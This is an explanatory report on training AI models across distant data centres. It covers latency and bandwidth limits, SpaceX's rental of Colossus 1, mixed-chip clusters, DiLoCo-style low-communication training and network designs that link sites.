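Papavasileiou and colleagues define "overlap" as the time spent calculating divided by the total time of the training step. An overlap of 1 means that all communication happens while the machines are calculating, and 0.5 means that they spend half of every step waiting. Some waiting is hard to avoid because the backward pass reaches the first layer last, when no calculation remains to run during the exchange of that layer's gradients.

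Faster chips make communication harder to hide behind computation. Nvidia's A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its successor, the H100, reaches 989 trillion. If an A100 takes 3 milliseconds to compute one layer and exchanging that layer's gradients takes 2, the exchange stays hidden. An H100 could compute the same layer in just under 1 millisecond, but it would then wait about 1 more millisecond for the exchange. The time per layer would fall only from 3 milliseconds to 2, even though the chip is more than three times as fast. More bandwidth would help if the exchange was slow because of the amount of data, but it would not shorten the propagation delay.

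Larger models have the opposite effect, because each layer takes longer to calculate. A larger batch also gives the machines more work between exchanges. But beyond a point called the critical batch size, adding data to each step improves the model much less, so the developer uses more computing for little benefit.

### Corning's simulation

Papavasileiou and colleagues used the ASTRA-sim simulator to estimate how overlap changes with distance. They modelled two sites, 0.3 to 1,000 km apart, with up to 8,192 GPUs in total, all A100s or all H100s. The simulated jobs trained 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The sites used data parallelism and exchanged gradients for every layer over a link of 100 gigabytes per second.

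The researchers compared ordinary fibre with hollow-core fibre, which guides light through a hollow channel instead of solid glass, so the light travels at nearly its speed in a vacuum. They assumed that this cuts propagation delay by about 33%. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) gives a similar figure of 31%, or 1.55 microseconds saved per kilometre. On the 16 km link above, that saving would reduce the one-way delay from 80 microseconds to about 55.

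Overlap was nearly complete below 10 km with either fibre and fell as the distance grew. Hollow-core fibre helped most between 10 and 100 km, where it raised overlap by up to 25%. Training the larger model on H100s took about 26 times as long at 1,000 km as at 0.3 km on ordinary fibre, and about 17 times as long on hollow-core fibre. The ratio of 17 to 26 almost exactly matches the ratio of the two fibres' delays, so the simulated GPUs must have spent nearly the whole step waiting for signals.

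In a smaller simulation with 256 GPUs, the researchers also doubled the bandwidth between the sites, but overlap rose by at most 0.66%. They concluded that propagation delay, rather than bandwidth, was the main bottleneck.

There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. All four authors work at Corning, which makes optical fibre and could gain if data centre operators came to prefer low-delay fibre. However, the results also discourage the very long links that would need the most fibre. The model's simplifications are a bigger concern.

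The simulation treats each site as a single, very powerful node, so it ignores congestion and switch delays, which would slow a real network further. It also assumes that GPUs calculate at their theoretical peak speed, although real training usually reaches about half of that or less. Slower calculation would leave more time to exchange data while the GPUs are working. At half the peak speed, the same waiting time would make a step about 13 times as long instead of 26.

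How often the sites exchange gradients probably matters most. Sending gradients layer by layer helps at short distances because the first messages can leave early, but at 1,000 km it can add the propagation delay many times to every step. Papavasileiou and colleagues warn that this pattern becomes very slow over long distances, and they leave combining gradients into larger messages to future work.

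The results for the two chips are also hard to reconcile. At 1,000 km, each training step took 26 times as long as at short distance on H100s, but only about four times as long on A100s. An A100 needs about 3.2 times as long as an H100 for the same calculation, so its step at 1,000 km would take about 13 times as long as the H100's short-distance step. The H100 would therefore take twice as long as the A100 at 1,000 km, but the paper states that H100s still finish each step sooner. The 26-fold figure is better read as a sign that frequent exchanges over long distances greatly slow training than as a forecast for a real training run.

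### Measurements and models from elsewhere

A test by Nvidia gives a very different result for the same distance. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, first at one site near Chicago and then with half of the GPUs there and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two-site run achieved more than 96% of the single-site speed, so each step took about 4% longer, even though the measured round trip was 21 milliseconds, about twice what the formula gives for 1,000 km of fibre. Cables rarely follow a straight line, and network equipment adds delay.

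Nvidia's software used a "hierarchical" all-reduce. The GPUs at each site first combined their gradients locally, the two sites then exchanged the combined results, and each site finally distributed the result to its GPUs. This reduces the data sent over the long link. The software also split the exchange between sites into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were calculating. Nvidia has an interest in a good result because it sells GPUs and networking equipment to companies that build such clusters. It does not report the link's bandwidth or the batch size, so other developers cannot assume they would get the same efficiency.

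Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* shows why such a small slowdown is plausible. It models a much larger run, spread across 23 sites on a 4,800 km fibre network. The propagation delay is 24 milliseconds and each step takes about 5 seconds, so one delay per step adds only half a percent. Sending the data takes far longer. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradients total 144 terabytes at two bytes each. If neighbouring sites are linked at 6 million gigabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. That is under 5% of the step, even if none of the exchange overlaps with calculation.

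Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, likewise found that bandwidth mattered more than delay when they simulated training Llama 3 405B at two sites. Varying the delay from 4 to 128 milliseconds had little effect, because each group of layers took about 109 milliseconds to run the forward pass of a microbatch, and much of the delay overlapped with that computation. Bandwidth had a large effect. With a link of 64 gigabytes a second, a pipeline between the sites took 1.3 times as long as training at a single site. At 4 gigabytes a second, data parallelism took up to three times as long as the pipeline.

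The formula allows for both this and Corning's finding, although they seem to contradict each other. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the pipeline messages are about 1 GB each, ten times the top of the range that Papavasileiou and colleagues describe for gradient buckets. M/B matters much more for messages of that size. Chen and colleagues' machines also calculate for longer stretches, which can overlap with more of the delay.

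The most useful independent check is by Li and colleagues, of Meta and Harvard, because it combines measurements with a simulation based on a real training job. They connected clusters of H100s through up to 500 km of spooled fibre and found that the time to complete an exchange generally rose linearly with distance, as the D/v term predicts. They then simulated a job on 100,000 GPUs and raised the delay of the links between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, equivalent to 10 and 200 km of fibre. This lengthened the training step by 7% with data parallelism between the buildings and by 10% with pipeline parallelism.

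Li and colleagues also simulated a job with a different arrangement of the work, on about 8,000 GPUs, close to the size of Corning's largest. They spread the gradients over rings of 1,024 GPUs and made 62 exchanges per step, so each GPU sent only small pieces of data at a time. A delay of 1,000 microseconds lengthened the step far more than in the 100,000-GPU job. This supports Corning's general warning about frequent exchanges of small messages. It also suggests that a developer can avoid much of the slowdown by choosing which parts of the job communicate over the long link, or by using methods that exchange updates less often.

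Long links also lose more data, which the simpler models omit. Networks send messages in small packets, and Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as those within a building. With the usual recovery method, the sender doesn't learn of a loss until a signal travels back, and must then resend the lost packet and those that followed it. When Li and colleagues added a loss rate of 0.02% to the 100,000-GPU simulation, the same increase in delay made the step 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with pipeline parallelism.

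Distance slows the training of small models on ordinary research networks even more, because they have little computation to do while data travels between sites. Rao (2026), in *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC*, trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a network of machines that academic researchers can use for free. With a delay of 57 milliseconds between Utah and Massachusetts, two GPUs at one site outperformed four GPUs split between the two sites.

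## Why did SpaceX rent out Colossus 1 instead of training on it?

SpaceX's AI lab built Colossus 1 to train its AI model, Grok. In May 2026, SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The most detailed explanation came five weeks later in a Bloomberg report, *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses at once, but Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the other two. Trying to connect them led to latency problems, which ageing network equipment made worse.

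The chips in Colossus 1 were also a poor match for those in Colossus 2 and 3. Colossus 1 had a mix of Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H200), the newer Blackwell generation and some older accelerators, while SpaceX built the other two more uniformly around Blackwell. According to Ludlow's sources, the company decided that Colossus 1 was worth more as a rental than as part of the larger cluster.

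SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. It had told investors that it was making money from unused capacity. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since capacity may be unused because it is hard to use. Some later coverage went further. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, wrote that SpaceX rented out the site because it could not make it work for its own models, not because it had capacity to spare. But most of the problems Ludlow's sources described came from joining Colossus 1 to other campuses, and the lab had already trained Grok 3 on Colossus 1 alone.

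### Ten miles of fibre

The distance between the sites is a weak explanation on its own. Light takes about 80 microseconds to cross 10 miles of fibre, or 160 microseconds for a round trip. If a training step takes 5 seconds, as in Epoch AI's example of a very large run, one round trip makes the step 0.003% longer. Making it 3% longer would take about 1,000 round trips per step, none overlapping with calculation.

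Nvidia's test and Li and colleagues' simulation of a 100,000-GPU job showed only modest slowdowns over much longer distances. SpaceX's cables may well be longer than the straight-line distance between the campuses, but even 50 miles of fibre would add only 0.4 milliseconds each way.

Engineers also use "latency" for the total time that data takes to arrive, including time spent waiting in switches. Ludlow's sources may have meant this longer delay, in which case the equipment matters more than the distance.

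### What ageing equipment can add

AI networks become outdated quickly, so even a site as new as Colossus 1 can be called "ageing". *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reported in September 2024 that SpaceX's lab had only just switched it on, so its first equipment was less than two years old when Anthropic moved in. The network cards in H100 servers typically run at 400 gigabits per second, while those in Nvidia's GB300 systems run at 800.

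Ludlow did not report which equipment was old, how much data the links could carry or how often they failed. Older equipment can slow a joint training run in several ways, but there is no public evidence about which of them affected Colossus 1.

One possible reason is that there was too little bandwidth between the sites. At two bytes each, the gradients of a model with 1 trillion parameters total 2 terabytes. Forty links of 400 gigabits per second could send them to the other site in 1 second. With older optical parts that run at 100 gigabits per second, the same forty links would need 4 seconds, which is 50,000 times as long as light takes to make the trip. Part of that transfer could overlap with calculation, but a 5-second step would leave little margin for delays.

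Congestion can make this worse. The GPUs in a synchronous job tend to send their gradients at about the same time, so the traffic comes in bursts. When data arrives faster than a switch can forward it, the excess waits in the switch's memory, called a buffer. Older switches often have slower ports, so they take longer to clear the queue.

A 10-mile link also needs much larger buffers than a cable inside a building. In many AI networks, a switch that is running out of memory signals the sender to pause. That signal takes 80 microseconds to reach the other campus, and data already on the fibre keeps arriving for another 80. At 400 gigabits per second, the switch must have room for 8 megabytes per link, compared with about 50 kilobytes for a 100-metre cable. A switch bought for use inside one building may not have enough memory for the longer link. It will then either lose packets or pause the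 sender so early that the link often sits idle.

Li and colleagues found in their simulation that any delay between sites does much more harm when packets are lost. Links can also fail altogether. Optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back, wear out, and dust on a connector can make a link drop repeatedly, stalling the whole job each time.

SpaceX could have fixed most of these problems with new switches, better optical parts and more fibre, but repairs take time. At the June price, Colossus 1's share of Anthropic's fee was roughly $700–900 million a month, depending on whether one divides the fee by the number of chips or by their speed. Each month of repairs would have cost SpaceX about that much in lost rent, so the decision that Ludlow's sources described looks sensible.

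### Faster chips waiting for slower ones

Ludlow also explained that older chips can slow down the rest of a synchronous job. For example, suppose a cluster has equal numbers of H100s and Blackwell chips, and each Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast, which is about the ratio for the newer chips at Colossus 1. The developer gives every chip the same number of training examples.

An H100 finishes its share in 1 unit of time. A Blackwell chip finishes in 0.4 units and then waits for the other 0.6. For each pair of chips, the cluster could have done 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 shares of work in that time, but it did only 2:

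2 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 57%

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in several versions. For a version 2.3 times as fast as an H100, the result is 61%. The cluster therefore reaches roughly 60% of its combined peak speed, before the other losses that affect real training.

The Blackwell chips would be faster without the H100s. On their own, they could do 2.5 shares of work in the time the mixed pair does 2. When the work is split equally, adding the H100s makes the job 20% slower, even though the developer is using twice as many chips.

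The remedy is to give the faster chips more work. The table shows how one H100 and one Blackwell chip might divide 14 training examples, if the H100 takes 1 unit of time per example:

| Examples for the H100 | Examples for the Blackwell chip | H100's time | Blackwell chip's time | Length of the step | Share of combined peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 2.8 | 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 3.6 | 5 | 80% |
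| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Unequal shares make the software more complicated, because it has to weight each chip's gradient by the number of examples that chip processed. If the average increase for a parameter is 0.2 across the H100's 4 examples and 0.4 across the Blackwell chip's 10, the correct update is (4 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.4) ÷ 14, or about 0.34. A simple average would be 0.3, which gives the H100's examples too much influence.

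The right split also changes whenever the chips' actual speeds change, such as when some overheat or fail. Engineers have to tune the code separately for each generation of chip. H100 servers join eight chips with very fast links, whereas Nvidia's GB200 systems join up to 72, so the best way to divide the model differs between them. The two groups may then hold different pieces of the model, and the software has to rearrange the gradients before combining them. This is all possible, but it takes skilled people and time, and it creates more ways for a long run to fail.

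Colossus 1's mix was much less lopsided than this example. Analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, estimated that the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so even if every chip got an equal share of the work, the site would reach 88% of its combined peak speed (220,000 ÷ 250,000). Epoch AI's estimate of 230,000 chips and 276,000 H100e gives 83%. SpaceX could have avoided this loss by giving the Blackwell chips separate jobs.

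The mix matters far more if Colossus 1 joins the newer campuses, where nearly all the chips are faster. The Memphis complex had about 670,000 accelerators by September 2026, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026). If that total includes Colossus 1, the other campuses had about 440,000 chips, or roughly 1.1 million H100e if all were Blackwell. Adding Colossus 1 would then increase the cluster's peak speed by at most a quarter, and only if the workload were perfectly balanced across the chips. That is a small gain for the extra effort, and it shrinks as SpaceX adds chips to the newer sites.

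### What the site could still do

A site poorly suited to one large training job can still do most other kinds of work. Inference is the clearest case because a small group of chips can process a request on its own. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte in 8-bit form. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the model needs two of them. Software then sends each request to a group with spare capacity. An H100 group may respond more slowly than a Blackwell group, but it does not slow the Blackwell group down.

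Anthropic needed this kind of capacity. Claude users had been running into usage limits, and Anthropic told them the deal would allow higher ones, according to Tom's Hardware. A weak connection to Colossus 2 hardly matters for answering users' questions, since the questions and answers are tiny compared with the gradients exchanged during training.

Colossus 1 is also well suited to experiments, since each can run on a group of identical chips. It could even have handled a separate large training run. By Mirae's estimate, it had about nine times as many H100s as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

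SpaceX could therefore have trained new models at Colossus 2 and used Colossus 1 for experiments or to run Grok. Ludlow's sources mentioned trouble with both developing and running Grok at Colossus 1, but delays between campuses and mismatched chips mainly affect joint training. The technical problems help explain why SpaceX kept Colossus 1 out of its largest cluster, but not why it had no better use for the site than renting it to a rival.

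### Other reasons to rent it out

SpaceX was getting little out of the chips it already had. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported from an internal memo that the lab's "model FLOPs utilisation" was about 11% across some 500,000 GPUs. This measure is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the calculations a model needs. A researcher at a rival company called the figure appallingly low, but added that most competitors struggled to get above 40%.

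The memo's 11% figure covered the lab's whole fleet, but Tom's Hardware applied it to Colossus 1 and blamed the mix of chips. Unequal chips would have reduced Colossus 1's peak speed by only 12–17%, so something else must have caused most of the loss. Training comes in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study the results, and poorly tuned software can waste much of a chip's speed. The lab had also lost more than 50 researchers and engineers since February, including some from the team that built the infrastructure for new frontier models, according to AFP's report in The Standard, *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*.

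Low utilisation makes renting out a cluster more attractive. If Colossus 1 matched the fleet's average, its 230,000 chips did as much useful work as about 63,000 chips at 40% utilisation. A tenant with better software could get more value from the site than SpaceX did, and could afford to pay for it.

Weak demand for Grok probably mattered as well. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, published in the week after the deal, described Grok as far behind its rivals in usage and popularity. A chatbot with fewer users needs fewer chips for inference, the job Colossus 1 was best suited for. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026), a software developer's blog post, suggests one possible reason for the spare capacity is that the lab built more than Grok's users needed.

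Despite weak demand for Grok, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, denied that the company had given up on building models, and Musk wrote that he would "never give up". The lab's later work gives these statements some support. Grok 4.6, which it released after the lease began, scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an independent index of model ability, according to the newsletter The Signal, so SpaceX could evidently train a competitive model without Colossus 1.

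The deal's timing also suited SpaceX's plans to go public in June. According to the prospectus, the AI lab and the social network X had together lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the first Anthropic and Google contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. Contracts of this size helped SpaceX, which was under pressure to justify a valuation of $1.8 trillion. Alderson also pointed out that Google is a major SpaceX shareholder and so gains from a higher valuation.

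But the rental business has continued since the share sale. Anthropic enlarged its agreements by October, and over the summer SpaceX discussed renting capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. Alderson estimated that the first two contracts would repay the roughly $40 billion cost of building the data centres in about 18 months, excluding running costs and the falling value of the chips. Returns like that gave SpaceX good reason to rent out capacity whether or not it was selling shares.

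Colossus 2 gave SpaceX somewhere else to train. The lab started that project in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts there within six months, according to SemiAnalysis. By the time Anthropic moved into Colossus 1, SpaceX had moved its training to the newer site. This fits Ludlow's report that the company wanted to keep its newer facilities for AI development.

However, SpaceX soon began renting out Colossus 2 as well. Anthropic and Reflection AI both have capacity there, and Google's contract is mainly for that site too, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. The chips at Colossus 2 are new and fairly uniform, so the technical problems at Colossus 1 cannot explain why SpaceX rented them out. Those problems are a good explanation for why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 first and in full, but high rents and spare capacity better explain why it rents out computing capacity at all.

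Reports of Musk's comments in November 2026 support this reading. The New York Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk had told staff to care more about how much money each chip earned than about benchmark scores. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports his warning that companies that could not cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out. Musk also briefly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (International Business Times UK, 2026). The name may have been a joke or a way to pressure staff. It also dates from August, three months after the first lease, according to *Ілон Маск заробляє на компаніях, які випереджають його в гонці штучного інтелекту* (InternetUA, 2026), so it is weak evidence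 of what SpaceX was thinking in May.

Kitson reported that SpaceX has since ended an AI tutoring programme and disbanded the team behind Grok's image and video tools, while planning to spend $74 billion on new facilities in Texas and Arizona. Popa (2026) reported on 29 November, in *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*, that Google wanted to rent more capacity from SpaceX.

Customers also pay for the kind of network that SpaceX reportedly struggled to build between its campuses. On 28 November, Musk wrote that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising, in some cases significantly, for tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in making SpaceX's capacity sound valuable, but his claim is plausible because large, well-connected clusters are harder to build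 than small ones. If rents for these clusters keep rising, SpaceX will give up more income by keeping part of Colossus 2 for Grok.

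## Can training methods and networks be redesigned to work across distant sites?

Distance slows ordinary training because the sites must exchange results at every step. Some researchers have changed the training method so that sites exchange less data, or exchange it less often. Others have kept the method and tried to improve the network between the sites.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known form of low-communication training is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Every site has a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. A round goes like this:

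1. All sites start from the same parameters.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps. Its own machines still exchange gradients at every step, but only over the fast local network.
3. Each site works out the net change in every parameter since the start of the round and sends these changes to the others.
4. The sites average the changes.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the parameters from the start of the round. Every site begins the next round from the result.

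Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0, one site moves it to 1.3 and another moves it to 1.1. The changes are 0.3 and 0.1, so the average is 0.2 and the new value would be 1.2. In practice the outer optimiser also has "momentum", which adds part of the changes from earlier rounds. A parameter that has risen for several rounds in a row will therefore rise by more than 0.2. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), momentum gives much better models than averaging alone.

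In symbols, with M sites:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)

Here θ_start is the set of parameters at the start of the round, and θ_m is the set at site m after H steps. The formula subtracts the new parameters from the old ones because optimisers move parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient. Δ can then be used as a gradient for the whole round.

The updates for a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, total 2 terabytes and take 20 seconds to send at 100 gigabytes per second. The table's figures are calculated for two sites that send to each other at the same time, take 5 seconds per training step, and do not calculate while sending.

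| Over 100 steps | Exchange every step | Exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Time calculating | 500 seconds | 500 seconds |
| Time exchanging | 2,000 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Share of time spent calculating | 20% | 96% |
| Bandwidth needed to hide the exchange completely | 400 gigabytes per second | 4 gigabytes per second |

The propagation delay also occurs once per round instead of once per step, so even an intercontinental link adds very little.

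### What rare exchanges cost

While the sites train alone, their copies of the model drift apart, and the average of those copies is usually worse than one model trained on all the data. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. After training on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 18.65 with 100 steps between exchanges, 22.67 with 500 and 28.17 with 1,000. The machines were busy 36–53% of the time at 100 steps and 74–85% at 500, so developers have to trade model quality for speed.

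Long intervals between exchanges seem to do more harm to larger models. Extending the interval to 1,000 steps had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. This is a bad sign for frontier developers, whose models are far larger, but it mainly applies to very long intervals. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, with only 24 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as the models grew.

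A developer can also shrink each update. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that sent their updates to a central hub over 1,000 km of fibre. Rounding each value to 5 bits instead of the usual 16 tripled the number of updates the link could carry but reduced quality by about 0.4%. Missing 2% of the rounds also did little harm.

Rounding errors can build up, however. In Reddy's tests on a network of only 22,000 parameters, the drop in quality with 4-bit values grew from 1.8% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640, because the hub kept an exact model while the sites worked from rounded updates. The drop disappeared once the hub applied the same rounded updates as the sites. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated even 1-bit values, but only early in training, so the precision that a large model needs late in training is still unknown.

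### Sending updates in pieces and not waiting for slow sites

Plain DiLoCo sends its whole update at once, so the link is idle for most of the round and then overloaded. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. If the sites split the 2-terabyte update above into 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps, they would send one fragment of about 83 gigabytes per step. That would take 0.83 seconds at 100 gigabytes per second, and the machines can keep training while the data travels.

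Streaming DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo, by Douillard and colleagues, removes this wait. Each group of machines, called a learner, trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program, the "syncer". The syncer updates a fragment as soon as a minimum number of learners, which can be just one, have sent theirs. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. If a learner breaks down, the rest continue, and it misses some updates and catches up later.

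The researchers tested the method on a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. They simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, with each chip failing about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. The cluster spent 58% of its time on useful work under ordinary training that could drop failed chips and continue, and 88% with eight decoupled learners. The average score on text tests was 69.7 for the ordinary model and 69.8 for the decoupled one.

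The scores of DiLoCo and ordinary models remained close at sizes up to 9 billion parameters, though not on every task. After further training, the 5-billion-parameter DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on a mathematics test, compared with 23.8 for the ordinary model. On a knowledge test, it scored lower, at 18.6 compared with 21.4. Differences this large in both directions suggest that the individual scores are noisy.

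Decoupled DiLoCo can also mix different chips, which was one of the difficulties at Colossus 1. In one test, Douillard and colleagues combined two types of Google TPU. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers then added further variation. When all eight learners waited for each other, useful work fell to 84%. When the syncer never waited, useful work rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests dropped from 37.6 to 25.7 because most updates came from a single learner. Having the syncer wait for a short "grace window" brought the score back to 37.0 and kept useful work at 100%. The method therefore still needs most learners to run at similar speeds.

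Most of these experiments simulated the failures on machines that Google controls. The best evidence from real distances comes from a 12-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind (2026) trained across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2–5 gigabits per second. At two bytes per parameter, a full update is 24 gigabytes and takes 38 to 96 seconds to send. If the run used the same 24 fragments as the other experiments, each fragment took 1.6 to 4 seconds to send, short enough to overlap with a training step of a few seconds.

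A model with one trillion parameters would need about 83 times as much bandwidth for the same step time, or roughly 170–420 gigabits per second. A single network card in one of Nvidia's GB300 systems can carry more than that, so bandwidth is unlikely to stop a frontier developer from using DiLoCo. The main uncertainty is whether a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be as good as one trained the ordinary way, since even a small loss of quality could waste a large part of an expensive run.

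When some sites are much closer together than others, a developer can exchange updates more often between the nearby ones. In Mehboob and Zink's PowerScale system, nearby sites wait for each other and combine their updates. Each regional group then sends one combined update over the long links without waiting for the other groups. In a simulation with 100 sites, this reduced the energy needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of up to 3.9, mainly because fewer GPUs sat idle and less data crossed the long links.

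### Placing layers at different sites

Pipeline parallelism between sites also reduces the traffic, because the sites exchange intermediate results instead of gradients for the whole model. GeoPipe, the system from Dai and colleagues that starts extra microbatches early to fill idle time, is the main experiment on physical hardware. A simple formula gives the delay it can hide:

hidden delay = extra microbatches × (forward time + backward time) ÷ 2

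If the forward pass of a microbatch takes 20 milliseconds and the backward pass takes 40, each extra microbatch hides 30 milliseconds of delay. Two would hide 60, more than the propagation delay between any two sites in the United States. Memory limits the number of extra microbatches, and the test's accelerators had 64 gigabytes each.

The three-site test used models with 13 billion and 72 billion parameters. Cutting the idle share by up to 79% made the training steps only about 9% shorter, which suggests that the chips were idle for roughly 11% of the time under the standard schedule, so there was little left to gain. The baseline was the standard schedule across the same three sites, so the test does not show how much faster a single site would have been.

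The method also depends on a network with predictable delays and no lost packets, which Dai and colleagues had, with links of 3.2 terabits per second. The results would be much worse on an ordinary connection. Zhang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training*, describe a 70-billion-parameter model whose sites send 30 megabytes per microbatch over a link of 200 megabits per second. Each transfer takes 1.2 seconds and each calculation takes 0.05 seconds, so the GPUs would be idle 96% of the time. Starting microbatches early cannot fix this, because the GPUs produce data faster than the link can carry it.

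Dai and colleagues point out that splitting the layers would let a company keep the first and last ones, which handle its private data, on its own machines and rent capacity for the rest.

### Changing the network between the sites

ScaleAcross, a network design from the Indian Institutes of Technology in Indore and Jodhpur, addresses uneven traffic and slow recovery from broken links without changing the training method. It is unrelated to Meta's similarly named ScaleAcross Explorer.

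Data centre networks usually offer several routes between two machines. A switch calculates each packet's route from its addresses and port numbers, so all packets in a stream take the same route. AI training produces a few very large streams at once, and two with the same port number may share one route while another is unused. In *ScaleAcross*, Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) divided the 16,384 available port numbers into four groups and assigned parallel streams to different groups. This reduced the gap between the busiest and least busy links by up to 13.7%. The benefit was smaller with 32 streams, because many streams spread out fairly well by chance.

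To detect broken links, the researchers added an existing protocol that sends a signal every 10 milliseconds and reports a failure after three missed signals. Traffic moved to another route within about 110 milliseconds, compared with 180 seconds under the default settings, during which a synchronous job would have stalled. This is a large improvement, although an experienced operator would probably have changed the defaults.

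The researchers ran these tests in an emulated network, in which software imitates the switches and links of two data centres. They trained a model of only 82 million parameters with a round-trip delay of 22 milliseconds. Each batch took between 5 and 11 seconds in the faster of two arrangements. Each batch produced about 312 megabytes of gradients, which take about 3 seconds to send once at the network's speed of 800 megabits per second. Better routing can use more of a link's capacity, but it cannot make up for a link with far too little capacity.

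A more ambitious idea is to have the network copy and combine the updates. If nine sites exchange updates directly, each must send eight copies of its update and receive eight others. With multicast, each site sends one copy, and the network duplicates it where the routes divide. Programmable chips at the edge of the network can then add up the incoming updates, so each site receives only one combined update.

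Shah and Blier (2026), in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, simulated training across nine cities on three continents, with a 1-gigabyte model and a 20-gigabit-per-second connection at each site. Sending one copy takes 0.4 seconds, so sending separate copies to the other eight sites would take 3.2 seconds. With multicast and enough memory in the chips, all nine sites could exchange their updates in 0.68 seconds, including travel time. The chips need memory because updates from nearby cities arrive first and must wait for those from farther away.

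In the same simulation, GPUs that waited for every exchange were idle about 80% of the time. Sites that kept training on parameters about a second out of date could train five times as fast. Most of that gain comes from not waiting, which Streaming DiLoCo also achieves without special chips. The simulated model was tiny, whereas a trillion-parameter model's 2-terabyte update would take 800 seconds to send over the same connections. A developer would still have to exchange updates rarely or rent much faster links.

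Shah and Blier work for the foundation behind DoubleZero, a network that has these chips, so they have a stake in the idea. They acknowledge that the network does not yet connect enough GPU clusters for a serious training test. Multicast also needs a network whose operators coordinate their equipment, which rules out the public internet.

### What frontier developers have disclosed

Google has trained models across data centres for years. Shah and Blier cite its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, in which Google disclosed that it had trained them in several data centres. According to Mehboob and Zink, Google now trains its largest models across several campuses and metropolitan areas.

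Gemini does not appear to have needed DiLoCo for this. Douillard and colleagues describe the method from Google's 2025 Gemini report as synchronous training that can continue on fewer chips when some fail. The whole system has to pause and reconfigure after a failure, and Decoupled DiLoCo was meant to avoid that delay.

Microsoft uses a dedicated network to join data centres in different US states into what it calls an "AI superfactory", so that they can train one model together. Mehboob and Zink write that the company extends pipeline or tensor parallelism between sites. Pipeline parallelism is much more plausible over such distances because it needs far fewer exchanges.

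Meta's jobs on about 100,000 GPUs run across several buildings, which are much closer together than Microsoft's sites. Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia is still the clearest long-distance measurement, but it used only 3,072 GPUs, so it does not show that a frontier-sized job would lose as little speed.

In all these cases, one company could choose or configure the equipment at both ends and had fast links between the sites. SpaceX's reported trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other campuses suggests that even these conditions don't guarantee success.

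### Training over the public internet

Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, used a system called Agora to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Volunteers with consumer or workstation-class GPUs joined Pluralis's machines for the training run. In total, 330 contributor machines took part, with about 60 connected at any one time. Over the 40 days, there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

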